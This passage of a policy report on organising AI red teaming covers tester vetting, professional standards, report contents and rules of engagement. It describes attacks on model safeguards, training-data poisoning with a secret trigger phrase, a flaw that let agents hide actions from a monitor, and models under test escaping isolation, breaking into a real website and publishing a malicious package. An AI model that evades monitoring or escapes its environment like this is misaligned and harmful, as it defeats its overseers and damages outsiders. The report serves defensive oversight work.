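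AI testers could get a leg-up too. If they had spent a week failing to get past a model's filters, they could move on to the version without safeguards that CSET suggests testing. The joint replay would also be useful. A developer's staff often watch for misuse of their products, much as a bank's defenders watch for intruders. If the testers and the monitoring staff went through the records together, they could see which attacks had raised an alarm and which had gone unnoticed. For this to work, the monitoring staff must not know about the test in advance, so the developer would need a small control group too.

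The timetable for testing banks does not suit AI developers. A nine-month test every three years works for a bank, which may use the same payment system for decades, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the test ended. Bank testers also work on live systems, whereas many of the most important AI tests have to take place before a system goes live.

Threat intelligence is harder to transfer from banking to AI. Banks have a long record of real attacks to learn from, and the Bank of England tells its intelligence companies to concentrate on what is probable rather than theoretically possible. That advice is sensible for banks, but for AI it could rule out the tests that governments care about most, since there is no record of novices using advanced models to start an epidemic. An AI coordinating body needs scenarios from experts in the relevant science as well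 as a history of past misuse.

Flags are also less clear-cut than in a security test, where a tester either reads the protected database or does not. Whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help is a matter of degree, so the coordinating body has to decide before the test how to measure help and how much would be worrying.

The bank process needs almost no change for one kind of AI test, an attack on the developer's own computers. Like a bank, an AI company has valuable systems, staff whom an attacker could trick and defenders who should notice an attack. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of the infrastructure behind advanced AI. Private companies that specialise in machine learning security would try to poison the models, for example by planting training data that makes a model misbehave when given a secret phrase.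 This split is sensible because breaking into a network and corrupting a model's training take different skills.

### An invented assignment

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer tells a coordinating body that it plans to release a new model in ten weeks. The body wants to know whether the model would help someone with no laboratory training grow a dangerous pathogen.

**Scoping, days 1 to 5.** The body assigns a test manager, a microbiologist and a security specialist to the case. They meet two of the developer's engineers and agree on which version of the model to test. Because nobody should practise on a real pathogen, they choose a harmless bacterium that takes similar skills to grow. The novice's task is to write a plan for growing it, which the staff divide into ten stages. A plan succeeds if two outside microbiologists, who do not know how the novice produced it, both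 judge that it would work. The staff also set conditions for ending a session, such as a volunteer starting to ask about a real pathogen.

**Assignment, days 6 to 10.** The body calls two teams from its roster, checks them for conflicts of interest and agrees to pay both. Team A, made up of three red teamers and two microbiologists, will try to get past the finished product's safeguards. Team B, made up of four researchers who have run trials on people, will measure how much the model helps when its safeguards are off.

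The body could have saved money by running a single trial on the finished product, but the result would have been hard to interpret. If the novices had failed, nobody would have known whether the model lacked the knowledge or had refused to share it. A refusal is much less reassuring, because someone may find a way around it soon after release.

**Access, days 11 and 12.** Team A receives ordinary customer accounts, which the developer promises not to suspend. Team B receives the version without safeguards, on locked-down computers in a supervised room. This is a lot to ask of a developer, but Kahn reports that Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use such versions.

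Testing runs from day 13 to day 27. The test manager speaks to each team every week but does not tell either about the other's results. Team A gets useful answers from the finished product on four of the ten stages. Team B tests 60 volunteers for a day each. Half can use the model and the other half only a search engine. In the model group, 12 out of 30 write a workable plan, compared with five out of 30 in the search engine group.

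The measured difference is 23 percentage points. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 45 points, so Team B can say that the model probably helps, but not by how much.

From day 28 to day 32, each team writes a report on its methods, results and failed attempts. Team A includes the prompts that worked so that the developer can reproduce its results.

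**Debrief, days 33 and 34.** The two teams go through their records with the body's staff and the developer. Team B's records show that the successful novices relied on the model mainly at stage seven, where they had to work out why a culture had failed to grow. Team A never got the finished product to help with that stage. Together, the records suggest that the safeguards currently block the most useful help, which neither team could have discovered alone. The body now knows what to test again if the developer changes the safeguards.

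The developer has about three weeks left before the release. If everyone worked full time, the case took 300 working days, 102 from the coordinating body's three staff members and 198 from the nine testers. That is a lot of work for one question about one model. A body with a budget for 3,000 working days a year could answer ten such questions, so it has to choose them carefully.

### Avoiding wasted duplication

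If testers can choose what to test, many will choose the same things, as Feffer and colleagues described in hurried crowds. A roster of experts might also concentrate on fashionable risks. For example, ten teams might look for bomb-making instructions in English while nobody checks medical advice in Telugu.

The simplest remedy is a shared record of which team has tested which risk, on which version of a model, in which language and for how long. The coordinating body can then assign its next teams to the gaps. TIBER-EU offers a partial precedent, since the ECB recommends that each country produce a general report on threats to its financial sector, so that the companies writing scenarios for individual banks can build on the same research. The organiser of a competition cannot assign participants, but it can release new targets in stages, as AISI and Gray Swan did, or offer larger prizes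 for neglected ones.

Sharing results also prevents repetition. British regulators publish anonymised lessons from their bank tests, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), so that other firms can fix the same weaknesses before their own tests. TIBER-EU authorities can allow a joint test when several institutions use the same important computer systems. Many AI products run on the same underlying model, so a coordinating body could have one team test the model thoroughly and then check only what each product adds, such as its filters or its access to email.

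Spring and Bawa want organisations to treat AI testing as part of ordinary software testing, partly to avoid running two parallel processes. This makes sense for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server, but is less convincing for the stereotypes Singapore's testers looked for, which take local knowledge to recognise.

Several governments may want to test the same model, which would duplicate work. To avoid this, TIBER-EU has one country's authority lead the test, while some take part in decisions and others only observe and receive the main documents at the end. AI institutes could copy this arrangement, but they would need to check that the results applied to the model on sale in their own countries, because a test of an earlier version, or of a product with different filters, may not be worth recognising.

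A shared record is seriously limited because nobody can assign a team to a risk that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's testers might never have noticed GPT-4o copying their voices if they had spent every hour working through a list. A coordinating body could leave perhaps a fifth of each team's time free to investigate whatever seems odd.

Paying a second team to test the same model is worthwhile when a missed flaw could lead to many deaths, when a developer disputes a result, or when the first team has found nothing and it is unclear whether the model is sound or the testers missed something.

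Comparing two teams' findings can also help to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose that Team B in the invented case had also attacked the safeguards, without any contact with Team A. Team A found 12 flaws and Team B found nine, including six that Team A had also found. Team B found half of Team A's flaws, so if it found about half of all the flaws, the total is about 18. Together the teams found 15 different flaws, which would leave about three undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

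The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, especially if they learned their methods from the same people. A second team with a different background costs no more than one similar to the first and is more likely to find something new.

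## Who should be admitted, and how should they be vetted?

A coordinating body that wants testers from many backgrounds still has to decide whom to trust with an unreleased model. Vetting means checking people's skill, identity, interests and trustworthiness before giving them access. A few tests justify very strict checks, but for most tests such checks waste money and keep out useful people. The body should therefore base the level of checking on what a tester could learn or damage.

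### What each check is for

Vetting combines several checks, and passing one is weak evidence that a candidate would pass the others. For example, a virologist with a spotless record may be careless with her laptop.

| Check | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated skill | Testers who find nothing and leave everyone falsely reassured, or who crash the system | Someone has to set and mark a test |
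| Subject knowledge | Testers who cannot tell whether a model's answer is right | Few people have it, and most of them have other jobs |
| Identity and background | Criminals, impostors and people who return under a new name after a ban | Fees, delay and loss of privacy |
| Conflicts of interest | Biased results, and testers who profit from early access | Loss of some of the most experienced people |
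| Security clearance | Spies, and people whom someone could blackmail | A slow and intrusive investigation that many foreign nationals cannot pass |
| Safe handling of dangerous or secret information | Leaks by people who mean well | Training, special equipment and supervision |

Skill at tricking models is easy to confuse with subject knowledge. Someone who has only the skill might get a model to explain how to grow a bacterium and fail to notice that the culture would die on the second day. A microbiologist would notice, but might give up after the model's first refusal. OpenAI's network required expertise in a field but no technical ability, whereas computer security schemes mostly require only technical ability. Few people have both, so it is usually easier to put together a mixed team.

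Background checks can put off people who would pass them. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its websites, and participants had to give personal information. The US Digital Service, a government technology team, says in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that hiring a private company to run the event helped calm any fears that the department was building a database of hackers.

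Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warns in a report on AI accountability that demand for qualified, fully independent evaluators could exceed the supply. Evaluators also lack a uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A coordinating body that rejected everyone with a past tie to a developer might have few people left. It could instead ask testers to declare all their ties and bar them from testing those companies' systems.

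A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see secret information. In Britain, the official guidance, *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders*, tells people who have one to keep reporting changes such as a divorce or a new person moving into their home. That is a lot to ask of red teamers who do only short tests, such as an afternoon checking whether a chatbot gives bad advice in Welsh.

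### How older schemes choose their testers

The European Union's rules for tests in which outside companies attack banks are the most precise. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires testers to be "of the highest suitability and reputability", which would be hard to check without more detail. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires an outside team to include a manager with at least five years' experience of red teaming and penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. The team also needs at least two more testers with two years' experience each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testers must provide at least five references and have insurance that covers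 misconduct and negligence.

The bank checks all this and sends the evidence to the authority before signing a contract. If the authority thinks the testers don't meet the requirements, the bank cannot hire them. In exceptional circumstances, such as when no qualified team is available, the bank may hire a less qualified one if it takes and records suitable steps to limit the extra risk.

Some banks can use their own staff as testers, with the authority's approval. These internal testers must have worked for the bank, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months, presumably to stop banks from hiring contractors just before a test and calling them employees. These banks must still use external testers for every third test, and the EU's significant banks must use them for every test.

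Britain applies stricter background checks to people who test government systems. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs the CHECK scheme for companies that do this work for public bodies and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold at least SC ("Security Check") clearance, and customers can require a higher level. Testers also need a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, "Practitioner" for team members and "Principal" for team leaders. According to The Cyber Scheme, an organisation that examines testers, a company applying to join must provide two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader.

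CHECK also bars testers from removing sensitive data from the customer's network unless the data will form part of the report. Once the customer confirms that it has received the report, the testing company must erase its test data or store them securely for as long as the law requires.

In *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, Cradduck (2025) tells testers who want to stay in the scheme to do CHECK work regularly, attend at least two NCSC events a year and keep records of their training. A team leader whose reports fall short could lose CHECK status. CREST, an industry body, says title holders must also keep a technical certificate valid, although Cradduck says a certificate that was valid when they applied covers them for three years.

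The US Defense Department vets participants differently depending on the target. Its 2016 event, Hack the Pentagon, covered public websites and admitted almost anyone who could pass a basic background check. The US Digital Service reports that 1,400 people registered and 250 submitted at least one report. They found 138 genuine and distinct flaws that earlier penetration tests had missed. The event cost $150,000, about half in rewards, while the department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million. The winners included high-school students, according to Federal News Network.

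The department was much more selective about who could test sensitive systems. It hired Synack, a company that tests its researchers' skills, confirms their identities and routes all their work through its own servers, so it has a record if anything goes wrong. The first job covered half a million lines of sensitive source code and a live application on a military intranet. It was worth $350,000, more than twice the cost of the whole open event, though the targets were also harder. Breaking Defense's *Hack us please x 3 DoD awards 3 bug bounty deals* (2018) reported that by October 2018 Synack's researchers were working on six sensitive internal systems, including one for moving files between classified networks. That month the department announced year-long assessments of its high-value systems (Doubleday, 2018, *Pentagon awards contracts to unleash more white-hat hackers on DOD's 'high-value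 assets'*).

None of this replaced open access. USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon* describes a channel that security experts can use at any time to report flaws in the Defense Department's public websites.

An AI network should not copy the EU's thresholds. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by October 2026 nobody outside the company could have spent five years attacking it. The demand for references would also have excluded, at least at first, the Melbourne lawyer who became the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform. CHECK's use of work samples is a better model. A coordinating body could ask applicants for two past findings that its own staff can reproduce.

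The Defense Department's approach transfers best, because it sorts systems by sensitivity before it chooses people.

### Three tiers

A network of AI red teamers could admit anyone to test products already on the market. It would vet people before they tested an unreleased model, and would also require a security clearance for weapons-related or classified work.

Take the invented model from the previous section, and suppose that it also reads users' email and answers medical questions in 40 languages.

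**Vetted testers** would do most of the testing before the release. The coordinating body would confirm their identities, ask about conflicts of interest and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. They would also need either proven skill, shown by two reproducible findings or a high place in a contest, or knowledge of a relevant subject. Team A's red teamers would qualify by their skill and its microbiologists by their knowledge. A Tamil-speaking nurse who had never attacked a model would also qualify by her knowledge, and the body could ask her to check the model's medical advice for errors such as telling a patient to double a dose. She would not need a security clearance for this.

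**Cleared testers** would ask the questions about real pathogens that no other tester should ask. Teams A and B worked with a harmless bacterium, so their results don't show whether the model would help with a dangerous one. Two government scientists could question the version of the model without safeguards, on a computer with no internet connection, and compare its answers with what they know from classified work. They might need only a few days, because Team B has already found the stage where the model helps most.

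**Anyone** could test a model after its release. A hobbyist might hide instructions in an email to see whether the assistant follows them, and a diabetic might notice that it confuses two kinds of insulin. Vetting these testers would achieve little, since they could buy the product anyway. They would still have to follow rules of engagement, such as never accessing another user's data. If someone unexpectedly got the model to explain how to make a weapon, they should stop and report it privately, and the body would pass the report to a cleared tester.

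Close supervision can replace some of this vetting. Team B's 60 volunteers used the version without safeguards, even though they would have failed any test of skill, because the trial needed novices. They could take part safely because staff supervised them and they asked about nothing dangerous.

Tiers also save a lot of work. Suppose 40 people test the unreleased model, another 500 test the public product, and vetting takes one staff day per person. Vetting only the first group would take 40 days, while vetting everyone would take 540, which is more than two full-time employees could do in a year.

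### Does vetting keep out the people who find unusual flaws?

Strict requirements can exclude good testers. NTIA warns that overly strict credential standards could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". People without credentials may also look in places that professionals do not.

Hack the Pentagon partly supports this objection, since a crowd that included teenagers found 138 flaws that professionals had missed. But 250 people submitted reports, probably far more than had worked on the earlier tests, so their number may have mattered more than their backgrounds. The 13-model competition is better evidence that a single person can matter, because one participant wrote the whole family of 63 similar attacks.

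Open contests are a good way to assess hobbyists, who often have skill but no references. Kennedy and colleagues report that choosing the CAMLIS team from the top scorers in NIST's open pilot produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. A high score does not show that someone is trustworthy, though, so the body would still have to check winners' identities and interests before giving them access to an unreleased model.

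Contests are less effective at recruiting people from the communities a system affects. A wheelchair user may see at once that a travel assistant's directions would leave her stranded at a station with no lift, but she may have no interest in competing to trick it. A coordinating body could approach such people directly, as Singapore did with cultural experts. It could ask disability groups to suggest testers, for example, and count personal experience as subject knowledge.

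Foreign nationals can join the vetted tier if the body does not require citizenship, but cleared work will remain closed to most of them. They could still contribute to it if the task is divided. A tester without clearance looks for ways past the safeguards using harmless stand-in questions, and a cleared tester then tries the same methods on dangerous ones. This will miss some problems, because a developer may protect the dangerous subjects with extra filters that the stand-in questions never trigger.

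Supervised access can help people who cannot complete the usual checks in time. Synack routes work through its own servers, which takes fairly little staff time because employees can review the records afterwards. A supervised room gives more control but needs more staff. If one employee can watch six people at once, 60 one-day sessions take ten staff days.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the same strict checks to everyone. It also somewhat weakens the case for tiers, because if only an unvetted outsider would think of a particular attack, the network will not learn of it until after the release, when it may already have hurt someone. The vetted tier should therefore be easy to enter and require only what the particular test needs.

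### Could evaluators carry secrets to rivals?

Developers worry even about trustworthy, skilled people. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with talks between evaluators and AI companies, who said the companies feared that staff from embedded evaluators could take confidential information to competitors.

Most red teamers pose little risk of this kind. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary customer account sees hardly anything that a rival couldn't see after the launch. But an embedded evaluator may read the developer's code and talk to its engineers. Careful redaction can't solve the whole problem. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. For example, a developer might want to keep secret how it trained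 its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and an evaluator might need to know.

Reuters gives no example of an evaluator passing secrets to a rival. Developers run the same risk whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor, and the engineer probably knows much more than an evaluator does. But a developer that distrusts evaluators will show them less, so safeguards may be worth having even if the danger is small.

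One option is to have outside researchers work under supervision on the company's own devices. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both used OpenAI devices that never left the building and were accompanied while on site. They still found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Useful work is evidently possible under these precautions, though nobody knows what the researchers would have found without them.

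Keeping devices on site makes it much harder to copy files, but it cannot stop someone from remembering a training method that fits into a sentence. Having a company employee watch the evaluators, which Reuters lists among the measures under discussion, does not solve this either. It may also discourage an engineer who is worried about a model from saying so, because a colleague would be present.

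The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for an individual, but if the rule covered an evaluator's whole organisation, METR could have staff inside only one developer at a time, and comparing developers would be much harder. The older schemes offer little precedent for such a rule. CHECK testers may not work for two CHECK companies, but their company can have many customers. The EU restricts testers' links with companies defending the same bank, but it does not stop them from testing two rival banks in the same year.

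A cooling-off period could protect a developer's secrets by barring evaluators from working for its rivals for some time after the evaluation ends. The closest precedent, in the EU's Digital Services Act, addresses bias and so covers the time before an audit. According to NTIA, the independence of an online platform's auditor depends partly on what services it provided to the platform in the previous 12 months.

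A long cooling-off period would soon leave few evaluators available. Someone who spent a month at one developer and then had to avoid its rivals for six months could visit at most two developers a year. A narrower rule could bar evaluators only from joining a rival's research staff, where a remembered training method would be most useful, and still let them test the rival's models. The developer that asks for such a rule should pay evaluators for the work they have to turn down.

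## What professional standards should red teamers meet?

A skilled and trustworthy red teamer can still do poor work, for example by forgetting to record which version of a model she attacked. Professional standards exist to prevent this. They can apply to people, firms, methods or reports, and a network needs all four kinds because each leaves gaps on its own.

### People, firms, methods and reports

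Britain's CHECK scheme, for companies that test government computer systems, combines all four. Its standards for people require testers to hold certain titles and clearances. NCSC, which runs the scheme, divides the other rules into three parts. A company must protect its customers' information and name someone accountable for the service. Its testers must agree the scope with the customer, give priority to the greatest risks and look for every obvious weakness within the scope. Their report must follow a set structure.

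Standards can apply to testers, firms, methods or reports, and each kind has limits. A certificate shows that a tester once reached a certain level of skill, but not that her employer gave her enough time for the job. A well-run firm can still choose a method that misses the main danger. A common method makes tests easier to compare, but a bored team can follow every step and still overlook an unusual problem. A good report lets readers judge the work, but it comes too late to prevent any damage the test caused.

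Two of CHECK's less obvious rules would suit AI well. First, if a customer asks for a test that will not reveal how vulnerable its system is, the testing company must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record the advice and the customer's decision. An AI developer might, for example, want a two-day test in English of a product that it will sell in 40 languages. Second, testing companies must keep a contractual right to give NCSC a copy of each report, so NCSC can judge their work as well as their paperwork.

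Standards for AI testing are patchier. ISC2, a membership association for cybersecurity professionals, has published a code of conduct that nearly 1,400 volunteers helped to write, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber association launches code of conduct for security pros*. The code covers matters such as confidentiality, respect for the law and reporting concerns. Most of this applies to AI red teamers too, but a general code can't cover what they should do when a model produces instructions for making a weapon.

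An International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, listed by BSI as *BS EN ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026), sets the minimum knowledge and skills for security testers who check cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. It can be specific because another standard already defines what makes a module sound. Nobody has an equivalent description of a sound chatbot, so it is much harder to specify what a chatbot's testers need to know.

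The widest international agreement so far is on methods. The institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024 now call themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and their members are nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 they finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers only automated evaluations of language models. These evaluations use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance should therefore help with benchmarks, but it doesn't cover manual red teaming, in which a person tries one trick after another until something odd happens.

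### CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems

On 25 August 2026 CREST opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI, for firms that test products built on generative AI. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools and quality controls. CREST also examines how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence supports its conclusions.

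Accredited firms must be able to test the whole system, including the model's instructions, the data it draws on, its memory, its tools and other software that acts on its answers. Suppose a hospital's assistant runs on a well-protected model, but the software around it lets any user open any patient's file. Testing only the model would miss this flaw. CSET had complained in 2025 that most red-teaming exercises tested models in isolation, so CREST's scope is an improvement.

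Firms can apply without being CREST members, but they must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. This is sensible for testing the hospital's software, but it would be strange to require a university group that checks medical advice in Telugu to show first that it can break into computer networks.

A separate CREST standard, which opened on 28 July 2026, covers firms that use AI in their own penetration testing. A firm that uses a language model to search a bank's network for weaknesses might seek the July accreditation, while a firm that attacks the bank's chatbot would need the August one. The July standard consists of rules on how a firm governs its use of AI and an annex on using AI in penetration tests. A firm that breaks the rules can face CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures, according to Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first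 independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) reports that ten companies held the July accreditation by September. This accreditation does not show that any of them can test an AI system, so a buyer who sees "CREST" and "AI" on a firm's website should ask which accreditation the firm holds.

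The August accreditation is about security, and CREST's announced scope does not mention dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour. Dangerous capabilities include helping a novice to grow a pathogen. Misaligned behaviour means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend, such as an agent hiding its mistakes from its user. Neither requires an attacker to break into anything. In the invented case of the pathogen model, accreditation would be useful evidence that a firm could do some of Team A's work of getting past the safeguards, but almost no evidence that it could run Team B's trial with 60 volunteers or that it employed a microbiologist.

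CREST developed the accreditation with an industry working group, so the firms it judges had a say in the rules. Those firms know the work, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether accredited firms find more flaws than others.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has a broader plan to create a profession of AI assurance. AI assurance means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and it includes audits as well as red teaming. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the science and technology department (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down.

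According to the roadmap, customers cannot tell how good these companies are. One possible solution is for UKAS, the national accreditation body, to check that the companies work competently and impartially. But UKAS needs standards to check them against, and ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, points out that the roadmap acknowledges that few exist.

The government chose to start with standards for the people who do AI assurance. techUK, an industry association helping to deliver the plan, sets out the order of work in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. A group of professional and standards bodies would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that different roles need. The group would also work out what information assurance firms need from their clients. Professional certification would come later and probably begin with AI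 auditors, whose methods are the most mature.

The group, called the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It is due to run for an initial year under BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its first-year tasks include designing a way to register people who follow the code, but it has not yet advised on whether the profession needs certification, registration or both.

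By September 2026, a year after the roadmap, the government had set up several of the organisations it wanted, but the code and the skills framework were still in progress. techUK's *One year on* (2026) says the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of testing systems, and a fund for new assurance tools was about to open.

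The change of government does not seem to have ended the plan. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a Starmer government document. But Kanishka Narayan, who launched the consortium as AI minister, still held that post when he gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* in October.

The new government's money and attention have gone mainly to security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) highlights another £120 million for AISI but nothing specifically for the assurance profession. In December, 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. Downing Street did not say in the announcement whether the standards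 would cover those experts' competence.

A network of red teamers should therefore not wait for a British certificate. Even if the consortium finishes on time in mid-2027, certificates for auditors will probably come before any for red teamers. The consortium's work on access to information may be useful sooner, since red teamers, like auditors, need to know what they can reasonably ask a developer to show them.

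### What a usable report contains

A coordinating body can set standards for reports straight away, because a good report looks much the same whatever method the testers used. The table shows what Team A might have written after attacking the finished product in the invented pathogen case.

| What the report states | Team A's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a user could get past the safeguards and obtain help growing the stand-in bacterium |
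| Model version | The version of 3 March, which the developer did not change during the test |
| Settings | Extended reasoning on, web search off, all filters on |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, with no view of the filters' records |
| Effort | Five people for 15 working days, and 4,100 conversations |
| Evidence | Prompts and full answers, 20 repeats of each successful attack, and a list of the attacks that failed |
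| Severity | High for one stage, where 16 of 20 repeats gave usable advice, and low for three others |
| Untested areas | Languages other than English, images, and conversations of more than an hour |

Settings matter because the same model can behave very differently under different ones. The organisers of the 13-model competition disclosed that they left extended reasoning on in only some models, so readers can take this into account. Without the row on effort, readers could not tell whether a short list of flaws was due to a strong model or too little testing. The US defence department's 800 medical findings are hard to interpret for the same reason.

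Testers tend to leave failed attacks out of their reports, but these are just as useful as successful ones. *Assessment and Certification*, an early draft of a security standard for language models, says a report should cover the tests the system passed as well as those it failed, and that testers should keep screenshots, electronic records and scripts that reproduce each problem. If Team A had failed 300 times to get help with stage seven, both the developer and the next team would want to know.

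The NCSC requires CHECK reports to group weaknesses of the same type. The same rule would help with AI, where one trick can produce dozens of apparent findings. For example, the 63 nearly identical attacks that one participant wrote for the 13-model competition would be reported as one group with 63 examples.

CHECK's method of rating severity would also suit AI red teaming. Testers rate each weakness as high, medium, low or informational, and the rating must reflect its technical seriousness, the harm it could do to the particular customer and any protections already in place. For example, if hidden text in an email can make an assistant follow a stranger's orders, the flaw is serious if the assistant can transfer money from the user's bank account and minor if it can only change the font of a summary.

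CHECK also requires testers to report any restrictions the customer imposed. Under the same rule, AI red teamers would have to state alongside their results that a developer had refused to let anyone test images. A CHECK report must begin with a summary for non-technical readers. AI reports need one too, because the people who decide whether to release a model may not be engineers.

How much detail evaluators should publish is less settled. UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and preventing others from reproducing dangerous behaviour. The obvious compromise is to write two versions of the report. Only the developer and the coordinating body would get Team A's successful prompts, and the public would get everything else in the table. Outsiders could still judge how hard the team had tried, but they could not confirm its results.

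AISI also reports disagreement about how rigid a template should be. A form designed for attacks on safeguards would have no place for Team B's comparison of novices with and without the model. A coordinating body could make the rows in the table compulsory and leave the rest to the testers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives a good reason to put the purpose first, which is that knowing the purpose helps readers judge whether the choice of method and data made sense.

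### When tests reached real systems

In the most alarming failures of 2026, AI models attacked real systems during tests that should have been isolated. Even an excellent report would not have prevented this. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, collects several cases that the companies involved had disclosed.

In one incident, Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, gave an OpenAI model a fictional target inside what was supposed to be a closed environment. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The target's name happened to match the address of a real website, and the model broke into that site.

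Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems from environments run by other companies. In one, the model was supposed to find a hidden piece of text. It did so by publishing a malicious package on a public site where programmers download code, and real computers later downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

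Three runs in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, but this figure is too reassuring. Many of the runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. A single run can also harm a stranger who never agreed to take part.

Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified the people affected. A mistake by one supplier can affect several developers at once, and they might not find it by checking their own work.

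The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a different cause. OpenAI was running the test itself, and its agents escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages for them. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. A careful check of the settings would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, but no check can reliably find a flaw that nobody knows about.

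### Rules of engagement

Security testers have long worked under rules of engagement, which set a test's targets, permitted actions, stop conditions and contacts. For the invented assistant that reads email, the rules might allow red teamers to hide instructions in messages to 20 fake accounts but forbid them to send anything to a real address. The testers would have to stop if they saw another person's data, and either the test manager or an engineer at the developer could end the test at any time.

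Rules like these would not have protected the owner of the website that Irregular's test reached. SC Media argues that a test's scope can be correct even when its environment is wrong. The 2026 cases suggest adding four requirements.

Testers should verify that the environment is isolated instead of relying on a supplier's promise. Before the first run and after any change to the setup, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Fictional targets should have domain names that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve for this purpose.

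Some tests need a live internet connection, such as a test of whether a shopping agent gives a customer's address to a fraudulent website. In these tests, the testers should list the sites the agent may visit, block the rest and watch the test as it happens.

The second requirement is stop conditions that work without a person. NCSC requires a CHECK team's leader to be reachable by the customer and the team throughout a test. This is useful when the attackers are human, but AI agents work too fast for it to be enough. A person who spent ten seconds reading each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face records would need about 49 hours. A program should cut the connection as soon as an agent contacts an address that is not on the list. A person can then decide whether it is safe to continue.

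Testing firms should also keep a record of every run. SC Media's list of what to record includes the version of the test environment, whether the client shared that environment with others, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, the date and where to find the evidence. An AI standard should therefore not adopt all of CHECK's rule on erasing test data. A firm should delete patients' names but still be able to tell a year later which network rules each run used.

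Finally, testing firms should have a duty to tell clients about faults they discover after the test has ended. Most contracts require a warning only if something goes wrong in the client's own project. SC Media proposes that firms also tell a client about a serious fault in any environment its tests used, even if they found the fault while working for someone else. The client could then ask which of its past runs the fault affected.

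Suppose a firm runs 900 tests for 12 clients between March and June, then discovers in September that its block on internet access was off for two weeks in April. If it kept good records, it needs only an afternoon to identify the 60 affected tests and warn the three clients they were run for. Otherwise it has to investigate all 900 tests or alarm all 12 clients.

The contract between a firm and its client gives no rights to outsiders, such as the owner of the real website. A network's own rules should therefore require testers to tell any outsider whose system they may have reached, and to help repair any damage. CHECK already requires companies to remove, as far as possible, whatever they leave on the customer's system. An equivalent rule for AI red teamers would include taking a malicious package off a public site.

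The cost of these requirements is a burden on small teams. A coordinating body could offer them a shared test environment that its own engineers have checked. This would be cheaper than every team building its own, but a single fault could then affect every test in the network, as Irregular's fault affected several customers. The body would therefore need outsiders to test the environment too.

### Should standards come now or later?

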